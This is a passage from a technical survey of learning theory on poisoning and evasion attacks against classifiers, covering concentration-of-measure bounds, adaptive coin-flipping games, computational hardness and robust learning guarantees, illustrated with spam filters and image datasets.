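Suppose a learner trains on a million messages, half of which have attachments, and has a secret sign, plus or minus, for each position in the training set. At a plus position, it adds one point if the message has an attachment and subtracts one if it doesn't. At a minus position, it does the opposite. It rejects the invoice if the total is zero or less, which happens about half the time. Adding or removing an attachment changes the total by two, so an adversary who knows the signs can bring a fairly typical total of 1,000 down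 to zero with 500 changes. If the adversary doesn't know the signs, each change is equally likely to raise or lower the total. Even with 3,035 random changes, the chance of bringing the total to zero is then less than one in 10¹⁸.

The theorem covers every *non-adaptive* method, which is one that fixes its list of candidate training sets before testing any of them. Suppose the list has polynomial length and each candidate differs from the original in at most n^(1−c) positions, for some constant c > 0. Then for large n, some choice of signs makes success hardly more likely with the method than with honest data.

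Adapting the search to earlier results does not help if the adversary tests only training sets it is allowed to submit. The search ends as soon as one of these makes the filter reject the invoice. Until then, every test gives the same negative result, so the adversary could have listed all its tests in advance. An efficient attack that learns about the learner only by running it must therefore test training sets beyond its budget.

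MUCIO does this when it fills the later positions with honest draws. The adversary can find the sign at the current position by comparing how often the filter rejects the invoice with and without an attachment there. The lower bound does not apply to an adversary who can read the signs in the learner's code.

### Adaptive corruption in coin flipping

The additive attack comes from the collective coin-flipping games that also inspired the attacks on data providers. In those games, the adversary picked the hostile players before the start. An *adaptive* adversary corrupts players during the game, based on the messages so far, which makes it far more powerful. For example, if the players elect a leader to toss the coin, it can corrupt the leader after the election.

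Ben-Or and Linial showed that a majority vote, in which each of n players contributes a fair coin toss, can withstand about √n adaptive corruptions. They conjectured that no game can do better by more than logarithmic factors. In 1989 David Lichtenstein, Nathan Linial and Michael Saks proved this for games in which each player sends a single bit. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Sunoo Park allowed longer messages in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015), but only for games with one message per player in which it does not matter who sent which message. In 2018 Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran Raz extended the result to games in which it does matter. Their general attack takes exponential time because it works recursively through all possible sequences of messages. They also gave a simpler proof of the 1989 result, from which Mahloujifar and Mahmoody developed the additive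 attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues also introduced the *strong* adaptive adversary, who sees a player's message before deciding whether to corrupt that player, whereas the ordinary adaptive adversary must decide beforehand. Strong and weak budget attacks on training data differ in the same way, and this difference determines whether the adversary can choose the outcome.

Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, illustrate this with a game in which each of n players sends a 0 with probability 1/n and a 1 otherwise. The outcome is 1 only if nobody sends a 0, which happens about 37% of the time. An ordinary adaptive adversary who corrupts half of the players can raise this to only about 61%, because it cannot tell who is about to send a 0. A strong adversary replaces each 0 as it appears, which takes about one corruption on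 average.

The same is true of the filter that rejects the invoice only if its training data contain no other invoice from the same supplier. An adversary can reliably remove those invoices only if it sees each message before deciding whether to replace it. Case 2 of both poisoning attacks depends on seeing the message first. If every message were a fair coin toss, the adversary would not need to see it first, because whenever one result lowers the partial average by τ, the other raises it by τ, and case 1 already applies.

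In coin-flipping terms, MUCIO is a polynomial-time strong adaptive attack that can bias the coin toward either outcome. With somewhat more than √n corruptions, it can raise the probability of an outcome from 1/n to 1 − 1/n. But each player sends only one message in this setting, so the attack corresponds to changing individual training examples rather than taking over a contributor who sends many.

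Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved the conjecture of Ben-Or and Linial for games in which players may speak any number of times. In the basic version of their attack, the adversary intervenes with probability proportional to the standard deviation of the partial average after the next message. When it intervenes, it multiplies the probability of each message z by 1 + α(v(z) − u) rather than simply sending the best message. The factor α is larger when the standard deviation is smaller, and setting α = 1 gives one-rejection sampling, the early p-tampering attack. Because the interventions are mild, the game proceeds almost as it would among honest players, which makes the attack much easier to analyse.

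For poisoning, this suggests that an adversary might need to corrupt only about √m of m data providers, even if each provider sends many batches. However, the attack can force only one of the two outcomes, and the adversary cannot choose which. A poisoning adversary needs the bad property to hold, so forcing the opposite is useless. Haitner and Karidi-Heller announced a strong adaptive attack that can force either outcome in any game, but described it as work in progress. Their proven attack also fails with probability 1/log log n, which shrinks so slowly that it is still about 0.38 for a million players (using natural logarithms).

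More recent work sharpens some of these bounds. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) describes a one-round coin toss that works against an adaptive adversary who controls up to ½√n of the n participants. The honest contributions alone push the total beyond ½√n in either direction with constant probability, so the adversary cannot always reverse the result. *Nearly-Optimal Consensus Tolerating Adaptive Omissions* (2024) considers a weaker adversary, who sees all the values in a one-round game with k players but can only hide some of them. Hiding at most 8√(k · log(1/α)) values is enough to force one particular outcome with probability above 1 − α, though again the adversary may not be able to choose which. An adversary who can only delete training examples is in a similar position.

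Coalitions fixed in advance have to be much larger. According to *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025), a coalition of order ℓ/log⁽ᵏ⁾ ℓ can control any game with ℓ players and k rounds in which each player sends one bit per round. Here log⁽ᵏ⁾ is the logarithm applied k times. The constant in the proof is 10⁷, so the bound exceeds the number of players for any realistic ℓ.

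### Where computational hardness can help

The time these attacks need grows with 1/μ, and for some learners no attack can avoid this. Suppose a learner computes a cryptographic hash of its training set, a number that anyone can recompute but that looks random, and rejects the invoice only if the first 66 bits are all zero. On honest data, the probability of this is about 10⁻²⁰. There are so many ways to change a handful of examples that at least one almost certainly produces the 66 zeros. But as far as anyone knows, even an adversary who has read the learner's code would have to try about 10²⁰ of them to find one that works. Computational hardness can therefore protect a learner whose failures are already extremely rare. If the rule required only seven zeros, the probability on honest data would be about 0.8%, and the adversary would succeed after about 128 attempts at changing a single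 example.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a case in which computational hardness protects a model even though an attacker with unlimited computing power would often succeed. Their example covers evasion attacks but not poisoning.

The construction starts from any classification problem and any classifier h that has a small risk but is easy to fool with small changes to its input. It adds a short digital signature to each input x, along with the public key for checking it. An error-correcting code protects the key against changes to a few bits. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input as tampered with.

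An adversary who changes x must also forge a signature for the new version or replace the key. If the signature scheme is secure, forgery takes too long for a polynomial-time adversary, and replacing the key requires changing a constant fraction of the bits that encode it. An adversary with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying all possibilities, and then needs only slightly more changes than it needed to fool h. Against polynomial-time adversaries, the error rate under attack is essentially the original risk of h.

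This construction counts a rejection as a success for the defender, but some systems, such as a car's traffic-sign classifier, must always give an answer. For these, Garg and colleagues built a different problem with two labels, in which each input contains many copies of the signature so that the adversary cannot alter them all. Efficient attacks then almost never succeed, while attacks with unlimited computation cause an error rate of about one half, which is no better than guessing. Unlike the first construction, which can protect an arbitrary classifier, this one works only for a specially designed problem.

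Both constructions assume that one-way functions exist, and the short signatures in the first require especially strong ones. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Garg and colleagues proved that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than computationally unlimited ones against a classifier whose inputs are easy to sample, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. They left open whether computational hardness can protect classifiers for practical tasks such as image recognition.

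These examples do not contradict the efficient attacks, which require the coordinates of the object under attack to be independent. In a signed input, the signature depends on the rest of the input. But the coordinates of a training set are whole examples, which stay independent when each is signed separately. Such signatures also wouldn't stop a poisoning adversary. In the construction of Garg and colleagues, every input has its own fresh key, so anyone can produce complete, correctly signed examples. The adversary can insert these unchanged, and the learner has no invalid signature to detect.

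## How the training-time bounds relate to evasion-time bounds

An evasion adversary edits an incoming message until the trained spam filter misclassifies it. Mahloujifar and colleagues treated evasion and poisoning in the same 2018 paper because concentration of measure limits robustness against both. For evasion, each point of the space is one test input and the bad region is the set of inputs the model misclassifies, whereas for poisoning each point is a whole training set. The mathematics is the same, but its premises usually hold for training sets and may not hold for real inputs such as photographs.

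### The evasion theorem

The *error region* of a trained model h is the set of inputs x with h(x) ≠ c(x). The probability of this region is the model's risk, which here takes the place of μ. A *metric* assigns a distance to every pair of inputs, and the adversary may move a test input by a distance of at most b. The *adversarial risk* is the probability that a random input lies within distance b of the error region.

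The theorem uses the *concentration function* α(b) of the input space. Take any set with probability at least 1/2 and add every point within distance b of it. Then α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that:

- If μ > α(b₁), an adversary with budget b₁ can raise the adversarial risk above 1/2.
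- If, in addition, α(b₂) ≤ γ, an adversary with budget b₁ + b₂ can raise it to at least 1 − γ.

To see why, suppose that the inputs within b₁ of the error region had probability at most 1/2. The remaining inputs, S, would have probability at least 1/2, so the inputs within b₁ of S would have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − μ. A set that large must overlap the error region, so some input in S would lie within b₁ of an error, which contradicts the choice of S. The inputs within b₁ of an error therefore have probability more than 1/2, and expanding that set by another b₂ leaves out inputs with total probability at most γ.

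Many spaces of high dimension N satisfy α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²/N) for some constants k₁ and k₂, once distances are scaled so that typical points are about N apart. Mathematicians call them *normal Lévy families*. They include the sphere, the cube and Gaussian data under ordinary Euclidean distance, and also permutations and product spaces under Hamming distance. In such a space, the adversary needs a budget of about

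√(N/k₂) · (√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ)).

The 2018 paper gives the bound as the square root of the sum of the two logarithms, which is smaller than its proof supports. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives the sum of two square roots. For product spaces under Hamming distance, Talagrand's inequality directly gives √(N · ln(1/(μγ))), which is the poisoning budget with N in place of n.

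| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the space | One test input with N coordinates | One training set of n examples |
| Fixed before the attack | The trained model | The learner and the bad property |
| Bad region | Inputs that the model misclassifies | Training sets that lead to the bad property |
| Initial probability μ | The model's risk | Chosen-instance error, or one minus the confidence |
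| Source of chance | Draw of the test input | Draw of the training set |
| Distance | Any metric on inputs | Number of replaced examples |
| Budget in a product space | √(N · ln(1/(μγ))) | √(n · ln(1/(μγ))) |

An evasion adversary edits each input separately, so a model with a 1% error rate can end up wrong on 99% of its inputs. A poisoning adversary alters the training data once, to give the trained model one bad property. It can make a spam filter wrong on most mail only if training on honest data would occasionally produce a filter that bad.

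### Independence and distance

Training data collected by independent sampling forms a product space, whatever the examples look like. Each example is a single coordinate, so the pixels within one training image may depend on each other in any way without affecting the poisoning theorem. Only dependence between examples matters, such as between emails in the same thread, and the collector often knows something about it. For evasion, the coordinates are the pixels, and nobody chose the distribution of photographs to make them independent. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

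Hamming distance also suits training sets better than it suits images. An adversary who controls a contribution can replace it with anything, so counting every replacement as one change is reasonable. For an image, the number of changed pixels is one possible measure, but most research on evasion limits the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change, because those limits keep the altered image looking like the original.

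The choice of distance can matter even when the coordinates are independent. Suppose inputs have 784 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the model errs exactly when the first coordinate is below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time. If the adversary may shift every coordinate by up to one standard deviation, it can cause errors only on inputs whose first coordinate is below −0.645, which are 26% of the total. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that every other error region of the same probability expands at least as much under such shifts, so no model with the same 5% error rate can be more robust to them. Under Hamming distance, the adversary can cause an error on every input by changing only the first coordinate, for example to −2.

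### What the initial probability measures

A model's risk is much easier to measure than its learner's chosen-instance error. A test set of 10,000 labelled messages is enough to estimate a risk of 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points. Estimating a chosen-instance error of 1% equally well would require drawing 10,000 fresh training sets and training the filter on each.

Either probability can be positive when the other is zero. If every training run produces a filter that is wrong about the same 1% of messages, a poisoning adversary has no chance of error to amplify on the other 99%, but an evasion adversary can use the fixed 1% against almost all messages if the space of messages is concentrated. If one training run instead produces a filter without errors, the evasion theorem does not apply because the error region is empty. A different draw of the training data might still have produced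 a worse filter, and that possibility is enough for a poisoning adversary.

More training data affects the two budgets differently. It usually lowers the risk but leaves the input dimension N unchanged, so the evasion budget grows slowly. For inputs with 784 independent pixels and γ = 0.01, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.01% raises the evasion budget from 85 pixels to 104. For poisoning, more examples increase the dimension of the space.

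Unlike the poisoning theorem, the evasion theorem does not require a deterministic learner, because training is over before the attack starts. Randomness in the model's predictions still helps the defender. Diochnos and colleagues handle this case by expanding the set of inputs on which the model is wrong at least half the time. The adversary can move nearly every input into that set, but this guarantees an error only about half the time.

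### When an altered input counts as an error

An evasion attack changes the input, so the correct label may change too. Researchers have therefore used three definitions of a successful attack that turns x into x′:

- *Error region*: the model is wrong about the new input, h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- *Corrupted input*: the model's answer differs from the correct label of the original, h(x′) ≠ c(x).
- *Prediction change*: the model's answer differs from its earlier answer, h(x′) ≠ h(x).

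For tiny changes to photographs, the definitions nearly always agree, since the true label stays the same and an accurate model was usually right on the original. They can disagree in other cases. For example, if a fraudster replaces the account number on a genuine invoice and the filter still lets it through, the filter has made an error under the first definition but not under the other two, because its answer is unchanged and matches the original invoice's label.

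The reverse can also happen. Suppose an image consists of 784 random black or white pixels, its correct label is the more common colour, and the model always counts the pixels correctly. In a typical image, changing about a dozen pixels reverses the majority, so the correct label and the model's answer both change. The model's error region is empty, but under the second and third definitions nearly every image has an adversarial example close by.

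The evasion theorem above relies on the error-region definition. Someone who cares only about changes that preserve the label can object that the altered inputs may no longer belong to the original class. Mahloujifar and colleagues also proved a version for prediction change, which needs no initial error, only that no single label cover almost all inputs. One can then divide the labels into two groups, neither too improbable. By concentration, almost every input lies close to both groups, so the adversary can move it into the group that does not contain its current label. This applies even to a perfect model, but in that case the true labels change along with the predictions.

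The dispute does not arise for poisoning, because the adversary never changes the invoice x₀. Its correct label remains c(x₀), so a filter that assigns any other label is wrong under both the error-region and the corrupted-input definitions.

### Pixels and training examples compared

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If the pixels were independent, the evasion budget for μ = γ = 0.01 would be √(784 · ln 10,000), or about 85 pixels, which is 11% of the image. The poisoning budget is √(60,000 · ln 10,000), or about 743 images, which is 1.2% of the training set. Making the error certain would require changing about 42 pixels or 372 training images on average. The poisoning share is smaller only because the training set has more coordinates than an image does.

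The figure of 743 requires only independently drawn training images and a deterministic learner that fails 1% of the time in the relevant way. The figure of 85 assumes that a digit's pixels are independent of each other, which is false because they form connected strokes on a mostly empty background. When coordinates depend on each other, the conclusion can fail entirely, as it did for the filter trained on either a French or a German archive.

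A similar calculation shows that independent pixels describe ordinary photographs badly. If photographs had a million independent pixels and belonged to ten equally common classes, dividing the classes into two groups of five and applying Talagrand's inequality to each group would give a budget of √(1,000,000 · ln 400), or about 2,450 pixels. Changing 0.25% of the pixels would then be enough to move 99% of photographs into a different class, and this would hold for the correct labels as well as for a model's predictions. Yet people can still recognise a cat when a few pixels in a thousand are wrong. This is evidence that photographs are much less concentrated than independent pixels would be.

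### Measuring the concentration of image data

To give a limit for real images, the theorem needs their concentration function. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimate this function from samples. They search for a region that contains at least a set share of the images but grows as little as possible when expanded to include everything within the permitted distance. If the region grows only a little, concentration does not rule out a fairly robust model that errs only there. Searching all regions is infeasible, so for changes limited per pixel they cover dense clusters of images with boxes and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. They prove that the best region of this form approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together, although their search may not find that region.

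Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead. A half-space consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary, so its expansion is easy to compute. On the Gaussian data from the earlier example, where theory gives an expansion from 5% to 26%, their method found 26.4%. The box method found a region that grew to 90%, so it could badly overestimate concentration.

The table shows the probability of the best region each method found, before and after expansion. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

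| Data | Largest change per value | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Models did far worse than these limits. A CIFAR-10 model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained for robustness misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% after changes of up to 8/255. Even the box method's region, which began at about 14%, grew to only 29%. The 2019 study concluded that concentration could not be the only reason image models are vulnerable. In 2021 Prescott and colleagues concluded that it is not an important reason, at least for these collections. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had also found a large gap for Euclidean distance in *Understanding the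 Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), where they used image-generating models to stand in for the unknown distribution.

These estimates may be too optimistic about what a learner can achieve. Zhang and Evans (2021) point out in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the concentration function ignores labels. The region that expands least may lie well inside one class, where any sensible model would be right, while real models tend to err on ambiguous images. They scored ambiguity using labels from many people. An image's score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share for any other label. If 80% of people label an image "cat", its official label, and 20% label it "dog", the score is 0.4. Images that robust CIFAR-10 models misclassified had average scores between 0.17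 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

Zhang and Evans then searched only among regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For a model with an 8% error rate and changes of up to 8/255, the best achievable accuracy under attack fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%, so ambiguous images explained less than half of the original gap.

### Robust models and localized data

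Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if some model withstands Euclidean changes of a given size, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. They call this property concentration, but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, and later work calls it *localization*. Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the classes occupy small regions that are far enough apart, a model can be robust by assigning each region and its surroundings to the right class.

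Localization undermines a theorem that Ali Shafahi and colleagues had proved even for perfect models. They considered classes spread over the unit cube and showed that a random member of a class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance r, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

where U is the highest density of the class and the model assigns less than half of the cube to that class. If the class fits into a volume of e^(−aN), U must be at least of order e^(aN), and for large N the bound says nothing about changes with r² below aN/π.

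Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking the same photographs to a range of resolutions. As the resolution rose, the volume each class occupied shrank exponentially, which contradicts the usual assumptions of the concentration theorems. Attacks still became easier, as the theorems predict, both on standard models and on models designed for robustness. Forcing one particular wrong label was only slightly harder than forcing any wrong label, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the real distribution of images or the architecture of neural networks.

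Localized data can also help against attacks that change only a few pixels. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a classifier that surrounds the data of each class with boxes and assigns an input to the class of the nearest box. The distance to a box is the number of pixels that would have to change to reach it, so changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one. If the nearest box of another class is 20 pixels farther away than the nearest box of the predicted class, no change to fewer than ten pixels can alter the prediction. This guarantee relies on the same property of Hamming distance as the proof that most training sets lie near the bad region.

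None of this weakens the poisoning theorem. However localized the classes are, 60,000 independently drawn photographs form a product space with 60,000 coordinates.

### Attacks at both stages

Diochnos and colleagues combined evasion with PAC learning theory. They start from the fact that no finite training set can rule out every small error, and in a concentrated input space an evasion adversary needs only small errors to succeed.

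Suppose each input consists of 784 independent fair bits. One concept labels an input "yes" if its first 22 bits are all 1, and another requires the first 23 to be 1. The two disagree only when the first 22 bits are 1 and the next is 0, which happens about once in 8.4 million inputs. With probability above 99%, a training set of 60,000 examples contains no such input and so gives the learner no way to distinguish the concepts. Any predictions it makes on the inputs where they disagree are wrong at least half the time under one of the two concepts, so its risk under that concept is at least 2⁻²⁴. Because the inputs form a product space, changing about 129 bits per input then raises the adversarial risk to 99%.

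Even with 60 million examples, the same argument works for concepts that use 32 and 33 bits, and the budget rises only to about 149. In general, the number of examples a learner needs to withstand changes to a fraction ρ of the coordinates grows exponentially in ρ²N. This result depends on the error-region definition. Earlier work using the corrupted-input definition found that robust learning needs only polynomially more data than ordinary learning if a robust model exists.

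In a *hybrid attack*, the adversary poisons the training data and later alters the test input as well. Diochnos and colleagues limit the poisoning stage to removing examples. For example, a concept that requires the first 9 bits to be 1 and a concept that requires the first 10 bits to be 1 disagree on one input in 1,024, so an unpoisoned training set of 60,000 contains about 59 examples that distinguish them. The adversary removes these examples, although replacing them with correctly labelled examples on which the concepts agree would work equally well. Under one of the two concepts, the learner's risk is then at least 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%, and an evasion adversary can raise it to 99% with about 98 changes to the test input.

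A learner with enough data can overcome pure evasion, even if the amount is impractical, but not the hybrid attack. If the training set grows to 60 million examples, the adversary removes about 59,000 of them, still one in 1,024, and the risk stays above 0.05%. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that PAC learning is impossible in this setting for any number of examples, even when the concept class has finite VC dimension and is easy to learn without an attack. The fraction removed can be as small as one over any fixed power of N, whereas malicious and nasty noise must corrupt a constant fraction of the data to make learning impossible.

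Only the evasion stage of this attack uses concentration. The poisoning stage works like the earlier attack that removed all messages of one kind, and the adversary doesn't need to know how the learner works. Poisoning alone would do little damage here, since a model that is wrong on one input in 2,000 is good enough for many purposes. But it keeps the risk from shrinking as the data grow, so the evasion adversary always has an error region to move inputs into.

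### Whether robustness carries over

A model that resists evasion can come from a learner that is easy to poison. Suppose every honest image has 784 identical pixels, all black or all white with equal probability, and its label is its colour. A model that predicts the majority colour is always right, even after an adversary changes any 391 pixels of an image. Suppose the learner outputs this model unless more than n/2 + 1.163√n of its n training images are white, in which case it outputs the opposite model, which is wrong on every honest image. With honest training data, the learner outputs the opposite model about 1% of the time. With n = 60,000, a clean-label adversary can raise this to 99% by replacing about 570 black images with white ones.

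Immunity to poisoning does not protect against evasion either. A poisoning adversary cannot influence a learner that ignores its training data and always outputs the same model. But if that model has a risk of 1% on inputs with 784 independent pixels, an evasion adversary can cause an error on 99% of inputs by changing at most 85 pixels in each.

A stronger kind of poisoning resistance would reduce the evasion threat. Suppose a learner is right more than half the time on every test input, even after a clean-label adversary has replaced any 5% of its 60,000 training examples. By the argument used earlier for the invoice, its chosen-instance error on honest data must be below 2e⁻¹⁵⁰ for every input. Its mean risk is therefore below 2e⁻¹⁵⁰ too, and at least 99% of training runs produce a model with a risk below 200e⁻¹⁵⁰. For inputs with 784 independent pixels, the evasion theorem would need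 a budget of at least about 342 changes to guarantee success on 99% of inputs against such a model, compared with 85 for a model with a risk of 1%. A particular model might still fail after far fewer changes, because the theorem's budget must be large enough for the error region that is hardest to reach.

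## Which learners escape the impossibility results

If a deterministic learner fails on 1% of honest training sets, an adversary who can change about 3√n of the n examples can make it fail 99% of the time. Yet other theorems guarantee accurate learning from poisoned data, in one case even when the adversary supplies 90% of it. These results are compatible, in many cases because the guarantee concerns the risk, which is much harder to raise than the error on one message the adversary picked in advance.

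### One message or all of them

Suppose 75% of mail is of one common kind, which the learner knows to be legitimate. The other 25% consists of 50 rare kinds, each making up 0.5% of the mail and equally likely to be spam or legitimate. A training set of 10,000 messages contains about 50 of each rare kind, and the adversary may replace 100 messages.

To raise the risk, an adversary can replace all the messages of two rare kinds with correctly labelled messages of the common kind. The learner then has to guess the labels of those two kinds, which make up 1% of the mail. False labels would let the adversary do somewhat more damage, but a suitable learner would still keep its risk close to 2η, or 2%.

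If the test message belongs to a rare kind, a targeted adversary removes the 50 or so training messages of that kind, and the filter has to guess. A quarter of all mail belongs to rare kinds, so the filter misclassifies 12.5% of messages on average. The adversary's budget is the same as before, but it can poison the training set differently for each test message.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction to prove a lower bound on the error under targeted attacks, except that the adversary relabels the rare messages instead of replacing them. More data would not help the learner here either.

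The 12.5% is an average over test messages, but the √n theorem concerns a single fixed message, for which the effect can be far larger. For a rare kind of message, the attack raises the chance of an error from about 10⁻²² to 50%.

### Bad examples at positions chosen blindly

In their 2018 paper on p-tampering, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that a learner that outputs any hypothesis agreeing with all its training examples withstands indiscriminate attacks if the adversary must decide whether to replace each example before seeing it. The problem must be *realizable*, meaning that some hypothesis available to the learner gives every message its correct label.

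A clean-label adversary with a weak budget may base its choices on everything it has seen so far, but the next example is independent of the past, so the (1 − η)n examples it leaves alone are still a random sample from the original distribution. All labels are correct, so at least one hypothesis agrees with the whole training set, and any such hypothesis the learner picks also agrees with the untouched examples. The learner therefore has the same guarantee as with a clean sample of (1 − η)n examples, even though it cannot tell which examples are untouched.

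Under p-tampering, the number of positions the adversary controls is random, but it exceeds (p + s)n with probability at most exp(−2ns²) for any s > 0. Otherwise, at least (1 − p − s)n examples are honest, and the same argument applies to them. Realizable PAC learning therefore remains possible under p-tampering for every constant p below 1.

For example, suppose a filter learns the labels of 100 equally common kinds of message from 10,000 examples, with p = 0.9. Each position holds an honest message of a given kind with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that no honest message of that kind appears among the examples is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. The chance that at least one of the 100 kinds has no honest message is below 0.5%.

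This is compatible with the attacks on random positions. On honest data, a given kind is missing with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Repeated rejection sampling raises this probability to at least μ^(1−p), or about 0.0043%, which is almost the most that any adversary can achieve here. Even after this enormous increase, the filter nearly always learns every label.

An adversary with a strong budget sees each message before deciding whether to change it, so it can use all its changes on messages of one kind, as when it removed every message of kind 100 in the earlier example. The general construction uses about 2/η equally common kinds and two possible concepts. Under at least one of the two concepts, any learner has a mean risk of at least about η/4, however large the training set. The adversary needs to see only the current message to achieve this, whereas the weak adversary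 fails even if it remembers the original and altered forms of every earlier message.

Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether a matching upper bound exists for strong clean-label attacks. The upper bound of 2η for nasty noise matches up to a constant factor, and it applies here because a nasty adversary can do everything that a strong clean-label attacker can.

The argument for weak budgets does not cover targeted attacks, because a hypothesis with very low risk can still be wrong on the specific input the attacker targets, such as a particular invoice.

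### Robust statistics

Robust statistics is the study of how to estimate means, covariances and other quantities from partly corrupted data. In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Kevin Lai and colleagues, found polynomial-time methods for high-dimensional data. The methods' error depends on the share of corrupted data but grows little or not at all with the number of dimensions. These guarantees are compatible with the existence of attacks that work against every deterministic learner. As Mahloujifar and colleagues point out, the attacks amplify errors that already occur on honest data, so a method can resist them by making those errors rare enough.

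The median illustrates this in one dimension. Suppose 10,000 measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median of an unpoisoned sample has a standard deviation of about 0.0125. An adversary who replaces 100 measurements below the median with very large values can raise the median by about 0.025.

If the bad property is that the median exceeds 0.025, it holds for about 2% of honest samples and about half of the poisoned ones. If the adversary replaced 216 measurements, it would hold 99% of the time. A median above 0.1 occurs in about one honest sample in 10¹⁵, and the adversary would have to replace about 400 measurements to produce it in a typical sample.

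So the adversary can cause small errors almost at will, and robust statistics guarantees that they stay small. A small error in an estimate usually does little harm, but it can matter a great deal when a yes-or-no decision depends on which side of a cut-off the estimate falls. A filter's decision about the invoice may depend on such a cut-off.

### Targeted attacks on a shrinking share of the data

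*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that, in the realizable case, every PAC-learnable class remains learnable against an adversary who knows the test message, as long as η tends to zero as the training set grows. The budget b can be √n, for example, or even n^0.9.

If the adversary cannot see the learner's random choices, the learner can defend itself by training on k = √(n/b) of the n examples, chosen at random. The chance that this subsample contains an altered example is at most kb/n = √(b/n). With n = 1,000,000 examples and an adversary's budget of b = 100, the learner trains on only 100 examples, and all of them are unaltered with probability at least 99%.

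This method wastes most of the data. If a learner normally needs 1,000 examples, n/b must be at least a million. When b = √n, the training set must have at least 10¹² examples.

An adversary who sees the random choices can replace exactly the examples the learner will use. To handle this case, Gao and colleagues train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote on the label. Such a learner can be deterministic, and then the √n theorem applies to it. But for most messages, the vote errs on honest data so rarely that the budget the theorem requires exceeds b. The adversary can still force errors on messages that split the vote almost evenly, but PAC learning only requires such messages to be rare.

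For some problems, even a small fixed share of bad data is too much. A *half-space* labels points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Gao and colleagues considered boundaries through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with data distributed uniformly over the sphere. A learner that must output a half-space can succeed only if b is much smaller than n/√d.

Concentration of measure accounts for the √d. In high dimensions, almost all points on the sphere lie close to any such boundary, typically only about 1/√d away. Tilting the boundary by a slightly larger angle puts a typical test point on the other side, but changes the labels of only about 1/(π√d) of all points, or about 0.3% of the training set in 10,000 dimensions. If the adversary relabels those examples, the tilted boundary looks like the correct one.

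### Reliable labels and a fixed share of bad data

Hanneke and colleagues showed that, for a fixed η, the best achievable error in the realizable case is of order dη. Here d is the VC dimension, and the error is averaged over test messages and training sets.

The lower bound comes from the example with rare kinds of mail. There are d − 1 rare kinds, each making up η/2 of the mail, so together they make up (d − 1)η/2. The targeted adversary can make enough changes to remove any one of these kinds. The bound holds even if the learner makes random choices that the adversary cannot see.

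The upper bound comes from splitting the training data into batches of about 1/(7η) examples, so that at most about one batch in seven contains an altered example. The best learners reach an error of about d/N from N honest examples, which is about 7dη for one batch. A vote among models trained on separate batches has an error of at most 42dη, because the adversary can corrupt only a minority of the models. This learner is deterministic, so it has no random choices that an adversary could discover.

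The constants leave a wide gap between the theorem's lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is dη/32, capped at 1%, while at η = 1% the upper bound is below 100% only for d = 1 or 2. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error grows than for predicting its size. For half-spaces, Hanneke and colleagues also gave a learner that always outputs a half-space, with an error of at most 20d³η. They left open whether the d³ factor is necessary.

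### Noisy labels and the poisoned coin

So far, every message has had one correct label. In practice, half of the 10,000 readers who receive the same newsletter may mark it as spam. No filter can then predict the next reader's verdict correctly more than half the time. In this *agnostic* setting, theorists compare a learner with the best available hypothesis and call the difference in error the *excess error*.

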